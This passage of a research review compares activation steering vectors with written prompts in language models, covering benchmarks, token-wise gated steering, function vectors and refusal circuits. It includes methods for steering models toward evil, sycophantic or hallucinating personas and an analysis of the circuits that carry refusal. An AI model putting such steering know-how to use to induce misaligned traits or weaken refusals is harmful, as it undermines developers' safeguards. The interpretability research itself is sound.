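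This limits what one can learn by inspecting a vector. Stolfo and colleagues checked their vectors by listing the vocabulary tokens that each one makes more likely. The list for the instruction to answer in German, for example, included German function words. This check is reasonable for a vector computed directly from the difference between prompted and unprompted activations. But when vectors are trained jointly at every layer, two methods could reproduce the prompt's activations equally well and still produce nearly unrelated lists for the same layer. At most one of those lists could describe what the prompt itself adds at that layer.

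## Does giving each token its own coefficient close the gap?

If steering vectors do worse than prompts because they push every token equally, a method that varies the push from token to token should do better. Heyman and Vandeputte built such a method and compared it with constant steering and with prompts on three benchmarks. Varying the push usually helped when they steered a single layer, often by a lot. It made much less difference when they steered every layer, where constant vectors beat the prompts on character traits in two of three models.

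### The size of the gap

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts with a range of steering methods in two Google chat models, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. There are 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. They come from the labels of sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into a few active features out of many thousands.

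Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it brings in the concept ($c$), how well it responds to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. An answer that talks fluently about bridges and ignores the instruction gets 0, however many bridges it mentions. For each vector and concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five test instructions and reported the score on five others.

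Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering vectors averaged 0.543 and came from ReFT-r1, which trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make suitable answers likely. The ordinary difference-in-means vector averaged 0.239, and vectors taken from sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the ReFT-r1 vectors came close to prompting, with 0.633 against 0.698. But the larger model followed prompts much better, scoring about 1.07, and the vectors did not score higher on it.

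In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with supervision, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original comparison, so prompting would still be well ahead.

The gap also depends on the behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B by adding difference-in-means vectors at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

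| | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that a vector can shift a disposition, which affects almost anything the model writes, but cannot supply the biographical facts needed to answer as Marie Curie. That seems plausible for public figures. Their own tests of different coefficients fit this explanation less well, because in those tests the archetypes reached some of the highest peak scores and the personality traits peaked lower.

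Despite the near-tie on personality, steered answers were less coherent and less relevant to the question than prompted ones. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance. Prompted answers averaged about 88 for coherence, and the two prompted models averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance. If the steered averages include the strongest coefficients tested, which went up to 20, they exaggerate the damage. Even so, a trait score is hard to interpret without also knowing how coherent and relevant the answers were.

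A vector that works almost as well as a prompt has few practical advantages over it. The vector saves little memory. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) estimates that, with 4,096 tokens of text in a 7-billion-parameter model, a 100-token prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory for stored keys and values, while a vector adds about 0.02%. The paper presents resistance to prompts written to override the developer's instructions as a better reason to steer.

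### Prompt Steering Replacement

Heyman and Vandeputte call their method Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). It changes the activation $A_i$ of token $i$ to

$$A_i' = A_i + \alpha\,\lambda(A_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(A_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot A_i + b)$$

The direction $z$ is the same for every token, as in constant steering, but the method computes a coefficient $\lambda(A_i)$ from each token's own activation. Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the method steers a token only if $w\cdot A_i + b$ is positive. The global coefficient $\alpha$ scales the steering for all tokens, which lets a user turn the trait up or down.

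In the invented sentence "This is great work.", take $z = (1, 0)$, $w = (1.7, 0)$, $b = -4.5$ and $\alpha = 1$:

| | This | is | great | work | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation without the instruction | (2, 3) | (1, 4) | (5, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| $w\cdot A_i + b$ | −1.1 | −2.8 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| PSR push | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prompt effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The pooled relative error is 0.15, compared with 0.80 for the best constant push. Most of the remaining error comes from "work" and the full stop. They have the same activation without the instruction, so PSR has to give them the same coefficient, and 0.6 is a compromise. Two tokens in a real model almost never have identical activations, but a simple probe may still fail to detect how much other text competes for a token's attention.

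The single-layer version of PSR must reproduce the prompt's whole effect by steering at one layer. The all-layer version has a separate $z$, $w$ and $b$ at every layer and computes each coefficient from activations already steered at earlier layers.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR and their constant vectors in the same two ways, either to match the prompted activations (activation matching) or only to make the prompted response likely (output matching). This makes the comparison much more informative than one with difference-in-means vectors alone.

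If the ReLU outputs zero for every token, its gradient is also zero, so training can't improve the coefficients. The training loss therefore includes a penalty, $\max(0,\,1-\sum_i\lambda(A_i))$, which applies when the coefficients across a whole response add up to less than 1. The AxBench experiments leave out this penalty because it lowered the scores.

The training examples are responses that a model wrote under an instruction. Each character trait has 20 questions and five instructions, with ten responses to each combination, for a total of 1,000 responses. Automated judges rate the responses for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard any that score below half on either, so PSR learns only from the prompt's successes. If an instruction fails one time in five, PSR could outperform it even by imitating the other four responses imperfectly. During training, $\alpha$ equals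 the judge's trait score, so the probe has to learn where to steer but not how strongly a given response shows the trait.

### Character traits

The first benchmark uses the pipeline from *Persona Vectors* to make a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. The researchers chose their training settings using two other traits, apathy and humour. For each trait, they then sampled ten answers to each of 20 new questions.

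More steering generally increases the trait but reduces coherence, so two methods are hard to compare at arbitrary strengths. Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the value of $\alpha$ at which a method's text was as coherent as the prompted text, interpolating between the two nearest values. The trait scores below are for that value, out of 100 and averaged over the three traits. All the vectors except difference in means are activation-matched.

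| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference in means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Every layer, constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Every layer, PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the difference-in-means vector scored 30.2 and the prompt scored 95.7. Bas and Novak built their vectors in much the same way and tested the same model on misaligned behaviours, but found that vectors and prompts scored about the same. The studies differ in several respects, but the most likely reason for the different results is that only Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two methods at equal coherence.

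Most of the gap between steering and prompting closes without giving each token its own coefficient. In a test of three traits with 20 questions each, separate coefficients at one layer added 9, 25 and 12 points, while steering every layer with constant vectors added 38, 41 and 35. When every layer was steered, separate coefficients changed the scores by −3, +5 and 0 points, which is little for a test this small.

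Uneven effects may still matter. If the layers redistribute a constant push across tokens, as Heyman and Vandeputte suggest, PSR's probe may be redundant because the model already makes the effect uneven.

The probe's benefit also depends on how it is trained. With output matching at one layer, the probe added only 1 point in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 25 points with activation matching. With output matching at every layer, PSR scored lower than constant steering in two of the three models, for example 65.7 against 73.6 in Qwen2.5.

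The best evidence that selectivity itself is useful may be the two sycophantic responses that Heyman and Vandeputte show word by word. In both, the single-layer PSR steers most strongly at roughly the same tokens as the prompt, even though this output-matched version was not trained on where the prompt acts. I would like to see the same comparison for more responses.

Heyman and Vandeputte also report that at a fixed coherence of 80 out of 100, the single-layer PSR scores 91.1, 98.8 and 83.3, which beats prompting in the two larger models. But every method scores lower at the prompt's own coherence, so the prompted text must be more coherent than 80, and the comparison at 80 favours PSR.

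The coherence judge may give answers lower scores for hallucinating, which is one of the three traits that the steering is meant to produce. Its instructions reserve a score of 100 for answers with "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion", although they also allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100. This problem applies to all the methods, but not necessarily to the same degree.

### Format instructions

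On IFEval, where a script checks compliance, Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of format instruction and four models. The steered models never see the instruction. The table gives the percentage of answers that comply, with output-matched vectors:

| | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
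| One layer, PSR | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Every layer, constant | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Every layer, PSR | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Here the probe makes a very large difference at one layer, and the steered text is slightly more coherent than the prompted text in all four models. Prompting still outperforms the single-layer PSR in every model except Mistral.

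The constant vector may have performed badly partly because it was too weak. The researchers fixed $\alpha$ at 1 for both methods, without searching for a better value, so that they could compare them with the method of Stolfo and colleagues, which sets its own strength. Training may have settled on a weak vector because one strong enough to start a format would do harm at most later tokens. A model in the middle of a JSON answer, for example, will usually continue it without help. Adding the vector on top of the prompt raised compliance by 6 to 16 points, which hints that the vector was too weak rather than useless. A higher $\alpha$ might therefore have narrowed its distance from PSR.

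The single-layer PSR reached only 22 to 48% compliance with activation matching, compared with 55 to 66% with output matching. The lower result fits the view that one direction is too few to reproduce the activations under these instructions. Output matching also used one direction at one layer, so a method can produce much of the behaviour without copying how the prompt produces it.

Some instructions also contain a number or a phrase, for example "Include two sections". A vector trained for the general request cannot represent "two" in one case and "three" in another. If the five instruction types of this kind are excluded, the single-layer PSR beats prompting in two of the four models, and the all-layer version does so in three.

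PSR worked best when combined with the prompt. The single-layer version raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3-mini and from 61.8% to 85.5% in Mistral, though coherence in Mistral fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

### Concepts

Heyman and Vandeputte used AxBench's 500 concepts for layer 20 of each Gemma model. A language model stronger than Gemma generated the training responses.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
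|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant, output-matched | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| One layer, PSR, output-matched | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One layer, constant, activation-matched | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| One layer, PSR, activation-matched | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Every layer, constant, activation-matched | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Every layer, PSR, activation-matched | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

The all-layer PSR beats the prompt in both models. But at one layer, constant steering and PSR tie for the best result in the larger model, so separate coefficients don't always help. Changing the training target from outputs to activations raised the constant vector's score by 0.27 in the larger model and lowered it by 0.19 in the smaller one. Both changes are larger than any gain from the probe in the table.

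Separate ratings show where the advantage over prompting comes from:

| | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.719 | 1.760 | 1.072 |
| 2B, all-layer PSR | 1.064 | 1.427 | 1.042 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.055 | 1.858 | 1.132 |
| 9B, all-layer PSR | 1.202 | 1.743 | 1.096 |

PSR brings in the concept more than prompting does but answers the question less well, especially in the smaller model. The overall score favors this trade because it is a harmonic mean, which is 0 when any rating is 0. Prompted answers have an average concept rating of 0.719, so at least 28% of them got a 0 for the concept and therefore a 0 overall. If steering raises such an answer's concept rating to 1 while its relevance drops from 2 to 1, and its fluency is 1, the overall score rises from 0 to 1, but whether the answer is better depends on how much the user wanted the concept in it.

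The benchmark also tunes the strength of steering methods for each concept, whereas Wu and colleagues scored a single generation for the prompt. Trying several wordings, some more insistent than others, would give prompting a comparable advantage.

### Is it the choice of tokens?

At one layer, PSR has about twice as many parameters as constant steering. If activations have 3,000 entries, a constant vector has 3,000 trained numbers and a PSR has 6,001. Constant vectors at all layers of a 28-layer model have 84,000. Constant steering can't make use of more parameters at one layer, because the sum of two constant vectors is another constant vector. A better control would keep a trained PSR but give each token a coefficient drawn at random from those the PSR produced on other text. If the scores did not drop, they would not depend on which tokens get which coefficients.

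PSR and constant steering also differ in direction, because each learns its own. The design of *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* avoids this difficulty.

The method in that 2026 paper keeps difference-in-means directions fixed and trains only the gate, the function that sets the strength from the context. Its gates also tended to collapse towards zero, so the method adds a penalty that pulls the gate at every layer and token towards one fixed value. This penalty favours equal strengths, which works against the selectivity PSR is meant to achieve.

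*Right Token, Right Time* isolates the choice of tokens more directly, because it varies only which tokens are steered, not how many. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness. One of their rules for choosing tokens selects those whose activations point least towards the target. Another also takes into account how far the recent text has fallen short of the target.

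When only a small share of tokens could be steered, these two rules changed the behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random. For the two emotions, steering about half the tokens using the rule with a memory achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of steering every token. Choosing tokens by rule also degraded the text less. In Gemma, steering half the tokens against toxicity raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, from 23.0 to 24.5 with the rule that looks only at the current token, and to 30.2 with random tokens. Steering every token raised it to 41.2.

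The choice of tokens matters, at least when the budget is small, but the rules that worked best do not follow the prompt's pattern of effects. In the invented sentence, the simpler rule would pick "is", which has the lowest first entry, and pass over "great", where the prompt acts most strongly. At small budgets, steering at tokens where the model was uncertain about the next word did no better than steering at random tokens. This counts slightly against the idea that branching points are the best places to steer, although high uncertainty is only a rough sign of a branching point. The experiments did not include a rule that follows the prompt's own effect sizes.

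### Gates that correct what is missing

A formula almost identical to PSR's can serve the opposite purpose. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, steer several attributes at once, each with its own vector $\theta_t$ and gate:

$$A_i' = A_i + \sum_t \sigma(w_t\cdot A_i + b_t)\,\theta_t$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so no token can get more than the full vector, whereas PSR's coefficient has no upper limit. The method then rescales the activation to its original length.

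The larger difference is that Nguyen and colleagues train their vectors on activations from desirable and undesirable answers, rather than to imitate a prompt. The training makes the steered undesirable activations resemble the desirable ones as a group, so it doesn't need two answers to the same question. One penalty pushes the gate towards zero on activations that are already desirable. Another keeps it small on the rest, so that only a few tokens are steered strongly, and a third keeps the vectors for different attributes roughly perpendicular.

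In their example, a user asks how immigration has harmed the job market. The gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly shut at "the". The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on 100 toxic texts and 0.08 on 100 neutral texts. The method intervened on 3.9 tokens per toxic text and 0.6 per neutral text.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 49.9% to 61.9%. An earlier method that steers every token equally reached 52.7%, and putting examples in the prompt reached 55.3%. Without the penalty that protects desirable activations, accuracy was 57.4%, so leaving some tokens alone accounts for a good part of the gain. The researchers also compared ways of choosing tokens and attribute the improvement to choosing the right ones, not just to steering fewer.

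If we were steering a model toward flattery, a gate of this kind would learn not to steer the token "great", because its activation already resembles praise. But PSR would steer that token most strongly, because the instruction to flatter changes its activation the most.

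## When steering and prompting give the same answer, is the computation the same?

A steered model may match a prompted one's scores and have similar activations, yet compute its answers differently. To test for this, Shih and colleagues change a value stored inside a model and vary the next step, as in the earlier running-total example. They first show an edit that passes this test, then examine whether a common kind of steering vector works similarly.

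### An edit that changes the state

The test needs a task in which the result of every move from every state is known. Shih and colleagues used two such tasks, each with eight states. One follows the multiplication rules of the quaternions, an extension of the complex numbers in which the order of multiplication matters, so $ij = k$ but $ji = -k$. The states are $1$, $i$, $j$, $k$ and their negatives, and each move multiplies the current state from the left by $i$, $-i$, $j$ or $-j$. Apart from its sign, the result depends only on which moves occurred. The sign also depends on their order, so a model has to keep track of it. The other task uses the symmetries of a square. In both tasks, the model reads and writes arbitrary letters in place of the mathematical symbols.

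Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write down the state after every move. They then edited the activation of one written state at layer 12 to carry the opposite sign, without changing the text. The edit added the difference between the average activations of the two states, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace that separates the signs.

Suppose the text gives the value as $k$ and the edit changes the stored value to $-k$. The model should then write $j$ instead of $-j$ if the next move is $i$, and $-i$ instead of $i$ if the next move is $j$. An edit that only made the plus sign more likely would get the first case right and the second wrong.

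The model's next sign followed the edited state 80% of the time in the quaternion task and 91% in the other. With edits of the same rank in random directions, the figure was about 2%. When the researchers kept the edited state but swapped the move, the model produced the sign that fitted the actual move more often than the sign that fitted the other move, by 57 and 68 percentage points in the two tasks.

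An edit could also succeed without changing the state if an activation copied from a different text carried along the sign that came next in that text. To test this, the researchers copied activations from texts where the next sign was wrong for the current move. The model still followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases.

Only the model trained on the written states behaved this way. The original model and one trained only on final answers stayed at chance, although a simple classifier could predict the sign from the edited token's activation in all three. An activation can therefore contain information that the model does not use as a state. Training Mistral 7B on the written states also produced an editable state, with agreement of 93% and 94%.

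The effect also held when the model wrote the intermediate states itself. In the quaternion task, the final answer followed the edited value in 72% of the runs where the text was correct up to the edit, compared with 85% in the other task.

These are small artificial tasks, and the models were trained specifically for them. They show what editing a stored state looks like, but not that an instruction to be polite creates such a state in an ordinary chat model.

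In the quaternion task, Shih and colleagues also tried a function vector, a steering vector built from the outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to a task. The function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But the two changes had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the direct edit used. Later layers could still turn one change into the other, so the low similarity shows only that the function vector doesn't write directly to the same place.

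### Transplanting the prompt's own activation

The researchers compared steering with prompting on tasks that a prompt can teach through examples. Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples followed by a new word. A correct prompt might pair "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", while the shuffled version would pair "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". Both versions contain the same words, so comparing them excludes the effect of simply adding text.

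They built each function vector from the head outputs at the last token of 45 correct prompts. Using separate prompts, they chose a layer and a strength at which it worked well. The comparison then used 64 new prompts per model. Every intervention started from the shuffled prompt, and the researchers measured how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one from the same task. If $\Delta_i(c)$ is this gain on prompt $i$ for intervention $c$, the score is

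$$E(c) = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i(c)}{\sum_i \Delta_i(\text{reference})}$$

The reference replaces the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every layer above it. This includes the final layer, so the model's prediction for the first token of the answer is necessarily the same as with the correct prompt.

If the function vector works by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces, then transplanting that activation at the chosen layer should also work. The vector should also still work when scaled down to the size of the natural change, which is the difference between the correct and the shuffled prompt's activations.

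| | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation at every layer from the chosen one up | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Both predictions failed. In Qwen2.5 the reference gain was 4.41 in natural-log units. The function vector therefore multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 11 on average, while the transplanted activation multiplied them by 1.06. The vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen2.5 and 26 times as long in Llama.

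If the prompt's own activation at one site is not enough to reproduce the prompt's effect, the rest of the effect must come through other layers or other tokens. After the transplant, the last token still attends to the shuffled examples in higher layers. A steering vector that succeeds when added once at that site must do something there that the prompt doesn't.

The choice of layer makes this less surprising. Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, but took them from attention heads in higher layers of both models. The transplanted activation therefore couldn't contain the information those heads bring to the last token from the examples. This may also explain why the natural change was so small. A transplant above those heads might have worked much better, so a single activation may still be able to hold the task. The result does show that a vector can be effective at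 a layer where the prompt has barely changed the activation.

### What the large vector does

An addition this large might work in almost any direction. To check, the researchers tried several other directions at the function vector's full length:

| Direction, at the function vector's length | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The prompt's own natural change | 0.612 | −0.101 |
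| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the function vector for the task had a clear positive effect. In Qwen2.5, a function vector for a different task worked just as well, so the effect there can't depend on information specific to the past tense. This may be because the shuffled examples push the model toward wrong answers. If they pair "walk" with "sang", anything that weakens their influence could raise the score, whether or not it carries information about the task. The two models were also tested on different tasks, so the difference in results may have as much to do with the tasks as with the models.

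Shih and colleagues then tested whether later layers turn the vector into a task state that persists without it. They added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had computed from it. For all 14 vectors they tested, across four word tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late, around layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. This is evidence against an early conversion into a lasting state. But if the layers in between had already removed part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the activation the opposite way and could hide an effect that had persisted.

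A final experiment tested whether the vector is simply a signal to give the correct answer. The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers measured how the vector changed the model's preference for label 0 over label 1. A signal for the correct answer should raise this preference when label 0 is correct and lower it when label 1 is correct. In Qwen2.5, the researchers' averages imply changes of about −1.41 when label 0 was correct and −0.78 when label 1 was correct, so the vector shifted the model toward label 1 both times. In Llama, they imply changes of about −0.03 and 0.48, so the vector had almost no effect when label 0 was correct and shifted the model toward the wrong label when label 1 was correct. Without the vector, Qwen2.5 followed the assignment on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%.

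The researchers ran the size comparison and the transplant on only one task and one layer per model, selected because steering worked there, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt. The prompts taught a task by example rather than asking for a trait such as flattery. The objection to the vector's size doesn't apply to every method, since Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer vectors kept activations close to the prompted ones. Changing the next step, as in the quaternion task, would be a good test of whether the model also computes from those activations in the same way.

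### One belief, two ways to shift it

By contrast, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that prompting and steering have much in common. They treat a model's behaviour as the result of a belief about which concept applies, such as whether it is playing a narcissist. In Bayesian terms, such a belief combines a prior, held before seeing any evidence, with the evidence. They suggest that examples in the prompt supply evidence, while a steering vector changes the prior.

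On this account, the log-odds of the concept after $N$ examples, with steering coefficient $m$, are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the initial belief, $a$ sets the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ sets the effect of examples. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each additional example has less effect than the one before. (Here $\alpha$ is not a steering coefficient.) The steering term follows from assuming that the log-odds are linear in the activation, so adding $m$ times a fixed vector shifts them by the same amount for every input.

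For example, let $a = 2$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, four examples give a probability of 12% (log-odds of −2), and the model needs 16 examples to reach 50%. With a steering coefficient of $m = 1$, four examples are enough to reach 50%, and 16 bring the probability to 88%. A small change in the number of examples or the steering coefficient can change the probability a lot near 50% but hardly at all far from it.

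The researchers tested the formula on five personas in Llama 3.1 8B, among them narcissism and moral nihilism. The model saw up to 128 examples of questions answered in character, then judged whether a new statement was something it would say. The researchers fitted the four numbers to average behaviour and predicted the results for steering coefficients they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B.

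A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve when probabilities rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1. The number of examples at which the model crosses 50% is harder to predict, and the correlation for it was 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5. The formula's correlation was 0.96 on a task where the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, and 0.87 for personas that the models already favoured.

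The persona results can't come from a vector that just promotes the word "Yes", because half of the statements called for "No". They are therefore stronger evidence for a shift towards a concept than they would be if every statement had called for the same answer.

Still, the formula describes outputs, and two different computations can have effects that add up in the log-odds. Suppose one set of attention heads reads the examples and contributes 2, while the steering vector reaches the output by a separate route and also contributes 2. The total is 4, the same as if both had updated one stored belief. The fit also can't establish that steering changes the prior rather than the evidence. In the invented case above, a coefficient of 1 adds as much as the first four examples, and the total is the same whether we count steering's contribution as prior or as evidence.

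Bigelow and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with the transplant results. Examples and vectors may be interchangeable in their average effect on a yes-or-no answer, even if they work at different layers and tokens. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how models implement the updates, and note that steering usually worked in only one layer or a few and had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

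The formula also has a limited range, holding in Llama 3.1 8B for coefficients up to about 3 for three of the personas and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the answers moved towards 50% even after many examples, where the formula predicts near certainty. The experiments used examples rather than written instructions, so they don't show whether an instruction acts more like evidence or more like a change in the prior.

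In another experiment, Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts that contained examples. The vector's direction changed abruptly after the first example. When scaled to the same length, vectors computed with examples were also weaker than the one computed without them. They found this counter-intuitive and don't have an explanation. These results suggest that the direction separating the two answers varies with context, although the model of belief treats it as fixed.

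### Which parts of the model steering uses

Researchers could compare steering and prompting more directly if they knew which connections inside a model carry the effect of each. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied these connections for steering but not for prompting. They looked at refusal in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared runs with and without the steering vector on the same text, and estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the change in the next token.

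About 10% of the connections above the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The researchers call such a set of connections a circuit. The remaining connections recovered almost none of the effect.

In two of the models they also compared vectors made in three ways, one by difference in means and two by training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped heavily, with about 90% of the smaller circuit also in the larger one. A vector kept most of its effect when it could act only through another vector's circuit, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

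Cheng and colleagues then tested whether steering works by changing which tokens the model attends to or by changing the information attention carries from them. When they ran the steered model with its attention weights held at their unsteered levels, the steering effect fell by an average of 9%. Holding the value vectors, which carry the information, at their unsteered levels reduced it by 64%. The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing the information carried, and hardly at all by changing which tokens the model attends to.

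An instruction must enter the computation differently from a steering vector, because it takes a share of later tokens' attention. The computation after that could be similar, since once the instruction has changed some activations, later heads may also pass its effect on mainly through the values. Cheng and colleagues did not compare steering with prompting, and they examined only one behaviour, with one steering layer in each model. Their method could be adapted to make the comparison by finding the circuit for a written instruction to refuse, measuring its overlap with the vector's circuit, and checking whether the instruction and the vector each still work through the other's circuit.

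### Many vectors, similar effects

When several directions work, as with the three refusal vectors, the success of one doesn't show that the prompt uses it.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using the method of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. Some prompts ended with an answer that did or didn't show the behaviour, as in the original method. Others stopped before the answer and used an instruction or five examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and some combined these elements.

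Vectors for the same behaviour, taken from different kinds of prompt, had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors from all seven kinds of prompt shifted the answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly the best. Part of the difference in direction may come from where the researchers recorded the activations, because a vector taken at the answer contains information about the answer token and one taken just before it does not.

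The effect of steering also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer treatment of the same work, concludes that adding one fixed vector is often too simple to approximate how the model represents a behaviour.

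The source of the vector matters more when answers are open-ended. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) added each vector the same way and varied only the activations they built it from. The tasks included mentioning a given thing, such as coffee, and writing in a style full of emojis. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average across three models, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over the tokens of answers that already showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. An activation can thus contain plenty of information about flattery already in the text and still be a poor source for a vector that produces more of it.

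Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one correct vector even in principle. For small changes, the effect of a vector $v$ on the model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each entry of the activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

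$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors produce the same output. If the output depended only on the first entry, for instance, (2, 0) and (2, 5) would be equally good steering vectors, although the angle between them is 68 degrees.

The algebra is correct, but the argument needs a direction that has no effect on the output. Such a direction may not exist, because a model's vocabulary is usually many times larger than the number of entries in an activation, which gives $J$ far more rows than columns. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large models respond to far fewer directions than their activations have entries. This makes it plausible that many directions have very little effect, which is enough for the practical point but not for exact equivalence.

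Their experiments used five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5, and they count anything below 0.2 as negligible. How much this shows depends on the length of the original vector. If it had a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

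Their second comparison involves larger differences in direction. They computed one vector by difference in means and another as the direction along which the same activations vary most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. Two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores, so the comparison is informative only to the extent that each vector clearly changes the trait by itself. The sign of the second vector is also arbitrary, because activations vary just as much along a direction as along its opposite. If that vector had a strong effect, reversing it should reverse the effect.

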